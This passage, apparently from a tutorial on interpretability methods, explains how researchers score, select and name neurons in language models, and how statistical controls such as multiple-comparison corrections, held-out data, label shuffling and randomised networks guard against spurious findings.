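Suau and colleagues chose AUROC over average precision, which earlier work had used, because a random neuron has an AUROC of 0.5 even when the toxic and non-toxic sets differ in size. With their 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, a random neuron would have had an average precision of about 0.2.

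Scores can also miss neurons that respond in the opposite direction. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.1 separates the sets as well as one with 0.9, but its activations are lower on toxic text. Suau and colleagues exclude it because they keep only neurons above 0.5. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take absolute values before computing $t$, so a unit with an activation of 4 on every grammatical sentence and −4 on every ungrammatical one would show no difference.

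The cutoff should depend on what the list of neurons is for. A cutoff of 0.5 lets in neurons that are barely better than guessing. That does little harm in Suau and colleagues' method, which dampens each neuron in proportion to its score, so a neuron at 0.52 keeps 96% of its activation. But a score of 0.52 is a poor reason to call a neuron a toxicity neuron.

Many other studies keep a fixed percentage of neurons, such as the top 1%. This makes lists from different models easy to compare, but it always selects 1% of the neurons, even if none of them has much to do with the property. The researcher chooses the size of the list, so it isn't a finding about the model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues got the same patterns when they reran their main analyses with 0.5% and 5%, an easy check that more studies could include.

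### Scoring many languages at once

The scores above compare two sets. For several languages, Tang and colleagues proposed *language activation probability entropy*, or LAPE, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over the languages. They first compute the neuron's firing rate in each language, meaning the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. In gated layers they look only at the gate. They then divide each rate $p_k$ by the sum of the rates, so that the results add up to 1, and take the entropy:

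$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Suppose a neuron's firing rates are 0.60 in French, 0.02 in Chinese and 0.02 in Japanese. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.64, gives normalised values of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The entropy of these values is about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Equal rates in all three languages would give the maximum, about 1.10 nats. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

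Normalising discards information about how often the neuron fires. Rates of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also give 0.28, although this neuron is silent on more than 99% of French tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B that threshold is 0.515, so the filter keeps the neuron with a rate of 0.60 and removes the one with a rate of 0.006.

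The filter also rejects some neurons that are active in only one language. A neuron that was active on 40% of French tokens and never on any other language would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score, and would still fail. LAPE therefore finds neurons that are active through most of a language's text, and tends to miss neurons like one that is active only on French verb endings.

LAPE also depends on which languages are compared. If our French neuron has a firing rate of 0.60 in Spanish too, adding Spanish to the set raises its entropy from 0.28 to about 0.84. Without Spanish, the neuron looks specific to French, though it may respond to Romance languages in general.

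In LLaMA-2 70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons, with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of six languages but only 836 for English. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominated the training data. The low count could also mean that neurons active on English tend to be active on other languages too, which would raise their entropy and keep LAPE from selecting them.

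Simpler rules rely more on how often a neuron is active. One alternative that Tang and colleagues tried selects any neuron active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, and Rahmanisa and colleagues used a baseline that selects neurons active on every sentence. Both rules also select neurons that are active on all text, and the baseline produced large sets that overlapped between languages. Even two reasonable scores can select largely different language neurons from the same model.

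### The trouble with a threshold at zero

LAPE's threshold of zero makes sense for ReLU, whose output is never negative. But most current models use Swish (also called SiLU) or the similar GELU, which can output negative values. For example, Swish turns −1 into about −0.27.

A gated neuron then multiplies this small number by a second factor, as in Gerstner and Schütze's formula. If the gate's dot product is −1 and the other factor is 10, the activation is about −2.7. If the gate's dot product is 0.5 and the other factor is 1, the activation is about 0.3. LAPE counts only the second case as active, although the neuron adds about nine times as much to the stream in the first.

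In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the negative values that neurons take before the nonlinear function. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they selected the 1% of neurons whose values before the function were distributed least like a bell curve. They set these neurons' negative values to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. The models became much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, though Qwen was less affected than the other two.

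General damage to the models doesn't explain this. In a control, Kong and colleagues did the same to the 20–50% of neurons with the most ordinary distributions, enough to harm the models' overall text prediction as much as the main experiment had. Grammar stayed largely intact, while Llama's scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge fell more than in the main experiment.

For a given input to the layer, replacing a neuron's negative values with zero does not change its firing rate, because neither counts as active. LAPE would therefore give the neuron the same score before and after a change that badly damages the model's grammar. Kong and colleagues found this damage in a small group of neurons chosen for their odd distributions, and zeroing the negative values of a random 1% of neurons did much less harm. Ignoring the negative range may therefore matter little for most neurons.

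A researcher can avoid the problem by using a score that needs no threshold, such as AUROC on the signed activations, or by counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. Counting them separately would also find neurons like the English ones mentioned earlier, whose activations go negative for their language.

### Selecting neurons as a group

All of these scores judge each neuron on its own. A sparse probe selects several at once by training a classifier that may use only a few neurons. *H-Neurons* uses logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight $\theta_i$ and predicts a probability from the weighted sum of the inputs:

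$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \theta_i x_i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the average contribution of neuron $i$. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, usually fewer than 0.1% of the total, are the H-Neurons.

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. *H-Neurons* sets $\lambda$ using the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on trivia questions while the selected neurons are suppressed. The selection is therefore not purely observational, which matters when judging the paper's later suppression experiments, because suppression helped to choose the neurons.

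Gurnee and colleagues directly limit the number of neurons a probe uses. They first discard neurons whose mean activation differs little between the two classes of text, then train a probe on the rest, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and retrain. They repeat the last two steps to go from 256 neurons down to one. Discarding neurons first saves a lot of computation, but it can remove a neuron whose activation is 4 and −4 equally often on French and always 0 on English, because its mean is the same for both.

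Comparing probes that use different numbers of neurons shows whether a property needs several neurons, but not why. Gurnee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a probe for living female soccer players that succeeds with three neurons but not with any single neuron. The three neurons might represent the property in superposition, or one might respond to living people, another to women and a third to soccer. Sparse probes may also leave out neurons that repeat a signal the probe already has, so a neuron's absence from the probe is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the property.

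Researchers can also select neurons without a contrast. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) run two independently trained models on the same text and keep pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match by activation correlation. Untrained models gave few matches, so the method seems to find something that training produces. It avoids the risk of a badly designed contrast, but the neurons come without labels, and two models trained on similar data could share a neuron that responds to a quirk of that data.

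### Wording the result

If LAPE selects a neuron in LLaMA-2 70B, the researcher could write: "On Wikipedia text in seven languages, this neuron's gate was above zero on 60% of French tokens and at most 2% of tokens in any other language. It was among the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, with a minimum firing rate of 0.515." The recordings fully support this statement, which is about specific inputs, a specific score and a specific cutoff.

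The label "This is a French neuron" leaves out those conditions, and there is some evidence that they matter. When *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the *H-Neurons* selection on three question-answering datasets, no neuron was selected on all three. The label also makes it easy to confuse a neuron's preference for a language with its importance to the model's performance in that language. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) finds this confusion in activation-based methods.

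## Checking the selection against chance

A language model with 4 billion parameters might have 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 neurons. Suppose that none of them responds differently to French and English, but a researcher tests each one and calls it selective if its p-value is below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the neuron has no real preference. About one neuron in a thousand will therefore pass by chance, and the researcher will wrongly report about 348 language neurons.

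Some unselective neurons will have high scores by chance. With 50 texts per language, an unselective neuron's AUROC usually falls within about 0.06 of 0.5, but the highest of 348,160 such scores would be around 0.76. With 500 texts per language, the highest would be around 0.58.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) retells a famous example of this problem from brain research. In 2009, scientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an early transformer, using random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found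 patterns of activation that correlated with whether the review was positive, at p below 0.05. A correction for the number of tests should remove these findings.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 348,160 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00000014. This limits the chance that any unselective neuron passes to at most 5%, but many weakly selective neurons will also fail.

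The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass, called the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and keeps the first $k$ neurons. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and 3,000 neurons pass, the cutoff is about 0.00043. Chance alone would put about 150 of the 348,160 neurons below that, which is 5% of 3,000. *TopoLM* (2024) used this procedure across all layers to choose language-selective units. As *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes, the guarantee relies on the tests being independent, and neurons in the same network often aren't.

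*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to a single medical diagnosis in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its "neurons" are the 192 coordinates of the model's internal vectors at each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in all. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron and diagnosis whose association best combined strength and specificity. After a Bonferroni correction, the p-values were 0.0000021, 0.0057, 0.89 and 1.00, so chance could explain two of the four selected associations.

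The neuron with a p-value of 1.00 had the highest possible score for strength of association, because it ranked first among all 2,304 neurons for transport accidents. But every diagnosis has a top-ranked neuron, even if all the associations are noise.

The number of tests should include every analysis the researcher tried. Someone who compares three scores, four ways of combining tokens and five layers of filtering before choosing the most striking list has run up to 60 searches, so correcting for only one is too lenient.

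### Significant but tiny differences

As with neuron P earlier, enough texts can make a tiny difference significant, and correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't prevent this. With 50 texts per language and normally distributed activations, a neuron needs an AUROC of about 0.79 to pass the Bonferroni threshold above, but with 50,000 texts it needs only about 0.51.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on GPT-4's imitations. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 (83%) differed at p below 0.05, whereas chance would give about 1,640. Calling all of these neurons "literary" would not tell us much, because even a small difference can pass this test. Cohen's $d$ is more useful. It is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation within the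 groups. With the study's 156 and 153 passages, a neuron needs a $d$ of only about 0.22 to reach p below 0.05, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. Only 853 neurons had a $d$ above 1 in either direction.

Even those numbers should be treated with some caution, because Enkhbayar gives the largest $d$ as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. The passages also overlap and come from a single story, so they are not independent, and the test overstates the evidence they provide.

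### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Suppose the researcher picks the neuron with an AUROC of 0.76 from our unselective model and reports 0.76 as its selectivity. On 50 new texts per language, its expected AUROC is 0.5. The reported figure is high because the researcher chose the neuron for its high AUROC on the original texts. Neuroscientists call using the same data for selection and measurement circular analysis, or double dipping.

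Picking the highest-scoring neuron also exaggerates real preferences. If 1,000 neurons all have a true AUROC of 0.70 for detecting French, the best of them on 50 texts per language will probably score around 0.85.

In brain imaging, researchers usually made this mistake by selecting the spots whose activity correlated most strongly with a trait, such as a personality score, and then reporting the correlation in those same spots. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2009 critique by Vul and colleagues, which found that such analyses had produced spuriously large correlations between brains and behaviour. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) may have made a similar mistake in looking for neurons that respond to particular parts of speech. It kept the neurons that appeared most often for each category, then ran a significance test on how often they appeared. If both steps used the same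 texts, as they seem to have, the test would be biased towards finding those neurons significant.

The remedy is to choose neurons on one set of texts and measure them on another. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, looked for neurons that predict mistakes such as calling a search engine when no search is needed. They selected neurons using only a training set of 70% of their prompts, set the alarm threshold on a validation set of 15%, and then fixed everything before testing on the remaining 15%.

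They also kept all of a prompt's answers in the same set. The models had answered each prompt at least eight times. If some answers to a question about the weather had gone into the training set and others into the test set, a neuron that responds to weather could have seemed to predict mistakes on new data. Splitting passages from one book or sentences from one article carries the same risk.

Another option is to test each half of the data separately and require a unit to pass both tests, as *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) did for locations in the brain. With a threshold of 0.05, an unselective unit passes both tests 0.25% of the time. In a model with 348,160 neurons, about 870 would still pass by chance, so splitting the data doesn't remove the need for a correction.

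A held-out set is no longer held out if the researcher uses it repeatedly. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, therefore analysed each test set only once and did not adopt a new method in response to a failed test.

### Shuffling the labels

Instead of calculating how well an unselective neuron would score, a researcher can measure it. They randomly reassign the labels "French" and "English" among the texts, repeat the whole search, and record the best score. After doing this $B$ times, they compare the real result with the shuffled ones. Méloux and colleagues give the p-value as

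$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one})}{B + 1}$$

With 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. Shuffling doesn't require rerunning the model, because the recorded activations stay the same. The shuffled searches use the same correlated neurons as the real one, so the test doesn't assume that the neurons are independent.

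*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied this control to probes on models of brain-wave recordings. One probe had an AUROC of 0.793, while 100 shuffles averaged 0.502 and none matched the real result. Another probe, for distinguishing two kinds of dementia, had an AUROC of 0.670. Its shuffled scores averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, giving a p-value of 0.099, so the 0.670 is only weak evidence that the probe did better than chance.

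The researcher has to shuffle labels by whole text, because tokens from one text share its subject and style. With 100 texts of 1,000 tokens each, shuffling the labels of individual tokens would treat them as 100,000 independent observations. The shuffled scores would then all lie very close to 0.5, and almost any real score would look significant.

The check against chance should also repeat every step that used the labels. Eftekharizadeh's study shows why, although it examined directions in activation space rather than neurons. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, and the models later explained their own answers. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that accurately tracked which answer the expert had supposedly chosen. Intervening on this direction affected the explanation more than intervening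 on a random direction with matching geometry did. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction with the same procedure, the new direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure rather than from information about the expert's choice, which the comparison with a random direction had not revealed.

### Control tasks for probes

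A probe can outperform one trained on shuffled labels without finding the property of interest. Suppose a probe learns to tell nouns from verbs, and the same words occur in the training and test texts. It could memorise that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. If we shuffle the labels of individual tokens, "table" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so a probe trained on these labels has no consistent label to memorise and fails. The original probe would easily outperform it just by memorising words.

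In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to deal with this. A control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "table" might be in class 1, and "eat" and "chair" in class 2. These classes have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is different from a neuron's selectivity. A probe with 95% accuracy on nouns and verbs and 90% on the random classes has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar.

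Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity as well as accuracy in their study of M-BERT and preferred probes that did well on both. Selectivity is harder to use for choosing neurons because, as *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) points out, removing some neurons may lower a probe's accuracy without changing its selectivity.

Searches that don't use a probe can run into the same problem. A neuron that is active only on the word "said" would look selective for past-tense verbs, and also for any random class of words that included "said". Testing the neuron on past-tense verbs that weren't used to select it would show that it doesn't respond to past-tense verbs in general.

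### Untrained and randomised networks

A neuron can pass all of these checks even if the model has learned nothing. In a transformer with random weights, the token for "le" still has the same starting vector each time it occurs. Some neurons will respond strongly to that vector and to those for other common French words. They will be more active on French than on English, even on new texts, because new French texts contain the same common words. This preference comes from the text and the random weights, not from training. To find out whether training matters, a researcher can repeat the search on copies of the network with random weights.

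Méloux and colleagues did this with probes, using 100 randomised networks for each of three tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised BERTs. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised networks. For the locations of places, they used Pythia-160m and randomised everything except the token vectors. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Probes on the output of the randomised layers explained about 38%, and probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that.

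Most of BERT's layers could still contain information about grammar despite these results. As Méloux and colleagues explain, much of that information is already present in the tokens and survives random layers, so it is more interesting to measure how much the trained model adds. Replacing all the weights with random ones tests whether training contributed anything, whereas randomising only the layers and keeping the learned token vectors tests whether the layers added anything to those vectors.

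*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared trained models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions randomised in several ways. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which tokens activated it. In the largest model, the scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. When the researchers instead gave each token new random noise every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance, which suggests that the features of randomised networks responded to particular tokens.

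Features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

On the other side, the paper cites earlier work in which description scores clearly separated trained from random transformers with a single layer, and its own randomised networks scored relatively low when they were small. The authors also concede that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation, which the features might describe correctly. The same point applies to neuron labels. If a neuron in a random network responds only to "papers", then "responds to 'papers'" is an accurate label. Failing this check shows that the finding doesn't depend on training, which is a problem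 only for someone who wants to explain what the model has learned.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the broader objection that dead salmon results are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. They reply that many fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical, and that it would be better to apply them consistently. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems right for a researcher who only wants a list of neurons to intervene on, since false positives would only waste some experiments. The exemption does not justify publishing the list as a set of language neurons.

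### Neurons that pass every check

If a neuron passes all of these checks, its association with the property is probably real, extends to new texts of the same kind, and depends on the model's training. But the model may not use the neuron. For example, the bystander neuron B in our toy network would pass.

Ke and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. In the Qwen3 models, their detectors predicted unnecessary and missing tool calls with an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on new prompts. But changing the neurons the detectors relied on had no clearer effect than changing control neurons, and random sets of neurons predicted the mistakes almost as well.

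A neuron can also pass these checks with the wrong label. The food neuron that looked French because the French texts were recipes would have a tiny p-value and a high AUROC on held-out recipes and court rulings. It would score higher than it does with shuffled labels, and might well score higher than neurons in the randomised networks too. None of these checks can reveal the mistake, because they all use the same two kinds of text.

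## Naming a neuron and testing the name

To catch a mistake like calling the food neuron "French", someone has to test the name on other kinds of text or look at how the neuron affects the model's output.

### How a neuron gets its name

Most names come from *top-activating examples*, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, sorts the passages by the neuron's activation, reads the top ten or twenty, and writes down what they have in common. Because models have so many neurons, researchers often have another language model do the reading.

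In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to name all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read excerpts with the neuron's activation marked on each token and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". Using only that description, it then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

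Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Even a high-scoring description can leave a neuron's function unclear. In an example from OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, a neuron that is active on full stops might help the model to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and "active on full stops" fits both. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation.

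### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already found how much a neuron's name can depend on the text collection. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they opened with a date and described a historical event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each collection alone would have suggested a convincing name for the neuron, but the three names would have had nothing in common.

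To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the ten top-activating sentences for each of 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the neurons. They added 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
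|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across four text collections (the fourth was another sample of Wikipedia), each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 52% of the sets of random sentences, so anyone who names neurons without a second annotator should worry about labelling patterns that arise by chance. The results for random directions raise a different problem. If an arbitrary mixture of neurons looks as meaningful as a single neuron, a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit.

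Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, and a simple classifier could use the vectors to tell them apart. The furthest sentences in each collection therefore share a theme, but the theme differs between collections.

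Some patterns did hold in all four collections. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23–30% of pairings of a neuron with a common word showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairings showed one in all four collections, but that is far more than chance would produce.

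These "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, read at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence, not hidden units in a feed-forward layer. No nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so it isn't very surprising that random mixtures of them did just as well, and the result might differ for feed-forward neurons. But the names of feed-forward neurons can also change with the collection of text used. The neuron described earlier that is active on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would get a different name depending on which of these the collection contained.

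In a later reply, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argued that two precautions may avoid the illusion. One is to choose neurons by their outgoing weights. For each feed-forward neuron in the last few layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, they took the dot product of its outgoing vector with the vector $e_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and kept the neurons with the highest maximum:

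$$s_i = \max_t\; w_{\text{out},i}\cdot e_t$$

A neuron with a high $s_i$ strongly promotes a particular token, and this doesn't depend on the choice of text. The other precaution is to take the top examples from a mixed collection. Neo and colleagues used the Pile, which includes code, books and academic papers, and 46 of their 50 sets of top examples included text from three or more of its parts.

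Their neuron for the token "number" shows how this helps. It is active before "number" in "mobile number" and in the middle of "debuted at number one". A reader might name it for chart positions after seeing only music journalism, or for identity documents after seeing only official forms. Its outgoing weights point to "number" in both cases. Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text, and they didn't study weaker activations. Their approach also doesn't help with the many neurons that don't promote a particular token.

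### Trying the descriptions on new inputs

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions, sampling 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

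To test the "everything" part, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. The neurons were active on 64% of these phrases, which is the descriptions' precision. To test the "nothing else" part, the researchers searched a large corpus for phrases that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the description. Only 50% did, which is the recall. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

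$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4's descriptions had an average F1 of 0.56, while descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. GPT-4's descriptions therefore contained real information, but they were wrong about half the time in one direction and a third of the time in the other.

The low F1 is a more serious result than its correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original score. All 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

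Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. GPT-4's score used only ten excerpts for each neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong for half of what it covers. But the five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the mistake can show only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of excerpts do, the chance of this is

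$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

Some of the errors suggest better names. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended not to activate on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on "drastic" and "enormous" as on "negligible" and "tiny", so it probably responds to the size of a change, whether large or small. In most cases, though, the unexplained activations were unrelated to the description and formed a separate, coherent concept, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

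Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, but GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the strongest activations. A description could therefore be right about the strong activations and miss weak ones that hardly matter. This might explain part of the low recall, but not cases like the "minor changes" neuron, which activated just as strongly on the opposite words.

### Swapping the activations of named neurons

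A description could also correctly identify what a neuron encodes even if the model doesn't use that information, so Huang and colleagues ran a second test with interventions. They used simple tasks that GPT-2 XL gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". In an *interchange intervention*, they would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record a neuron's activation, and then run the 2023 prompt with that activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

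They did this for groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, places, people's names, times or plurals. Most of these concepts had two tasks, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they also swapped equally large groups of random neurons, and groups of neurons that activated strongly on the concept's words and weakly on other words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. Choosing neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers worked better than choosing at random, but still far worse than comparing activations directly. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the concept's effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

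The comparison wasn't entirely fair, since the high-correlation neurons had been chosen using the test prompts. Even so, the result suggests that much of the problem was with the descriptions rather than the use of activations. It also fits Antverg and Belinkov's finding that simply comparing average activations was the best way to identify the neurons M-BERT used. Researchers choosing neurons to intervene on may do better to record activations on their own task than to search a database of descriptions.

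### Better describers and the trouble with scores

GPT-2 XL and the 2023 version of GPT-4 are both long out of date. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to describe neurons and ran it on every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The descriptions matched a human expert's on automated measures. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* includes a test of these descriptions in which a language model uses each one to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. For 89.8% of the neurons, the first five had the higher average activation. This test is much easier than Huang and colleagues' F1, because an unrelated description would pass it about half the time.

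We can tell whether descriptions have improved only if we can trust the scores. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They start with a made-up neuron that is active on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

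| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Testing a name requires both precision and recall. If a neuron fires on pets, the narrower name "dog" can score as well as "pet" on precision, and the broader name "animal" can score as well on recall. Reading only the top-activating examples amounts to measuring recall, so readers who do this tend to accept names that are too broad.

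Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took a correct description and either randomly removed half of the inputs that fit it or added random inputs until twice as many fit. A good score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall). Correlation measured on a mixture of top and random excerpts, as in Bills and colleagues' method, fell for only 60% of real units when the extra inputs were added, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary correlation. The "2001" example relies on this weakness.

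Both versions of AUROC also failed, although AUROC is a good way to select neurons. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts mention pets, that 50 of those mention dogs, and that a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 100 pet texts and 0 elsewhere. Its AUROC for detecting dog texts is about 0.997, because its activation is 0 on nearly all the texts that don't mention dogs. The F1 of the description "dogs" is only 0.67, because half of the texts that activate the neuron don't mention dogs.

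Tests that use newly written sentences have a similar weakness. Sentences about dogs would activate the pet neuron and neutral sentences wouldn't, so the label "dogs" would pass. The 89.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the descriptions are too narrow.

A score can also be sound in principle but too noisy to use for individual neurons. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the describing model, or the wording of the description. When they redrew the examples from the same collection, Bills-style scores showed essentially no stable differences between features. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. Rewording the descriptions mattered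 much less.

They studied sparse autoencoder features, so neurons might behave differently. Reliability also looks low when the things being measured really are similar. But anyone who selects neurons for high description scores should at least rescore them on a fresh sample, for the same reason one measures selectivity on new texts.

### More than one description per neuron

Many of the errors that Huang and colleagues found came from trying to fit a neuron with several uses into one description. More recent methods allow several descriptions per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) scores both how well a set of descriptions fits a unit and how varied the set is. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a long description from the top examples, split it into single conditions and group the similar ones. GPT-4o then rewrote each group's description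 up to five times, each time keeping the candidate that best predicted the activations.

Neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5 descriptions each, and those in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5. Rewriting the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.47 to 0.57 in one layer of Qwen3-4B. If the same excerpts were used to choose among the candidate descriptions and to score the winner, part of this gain is selection bias.

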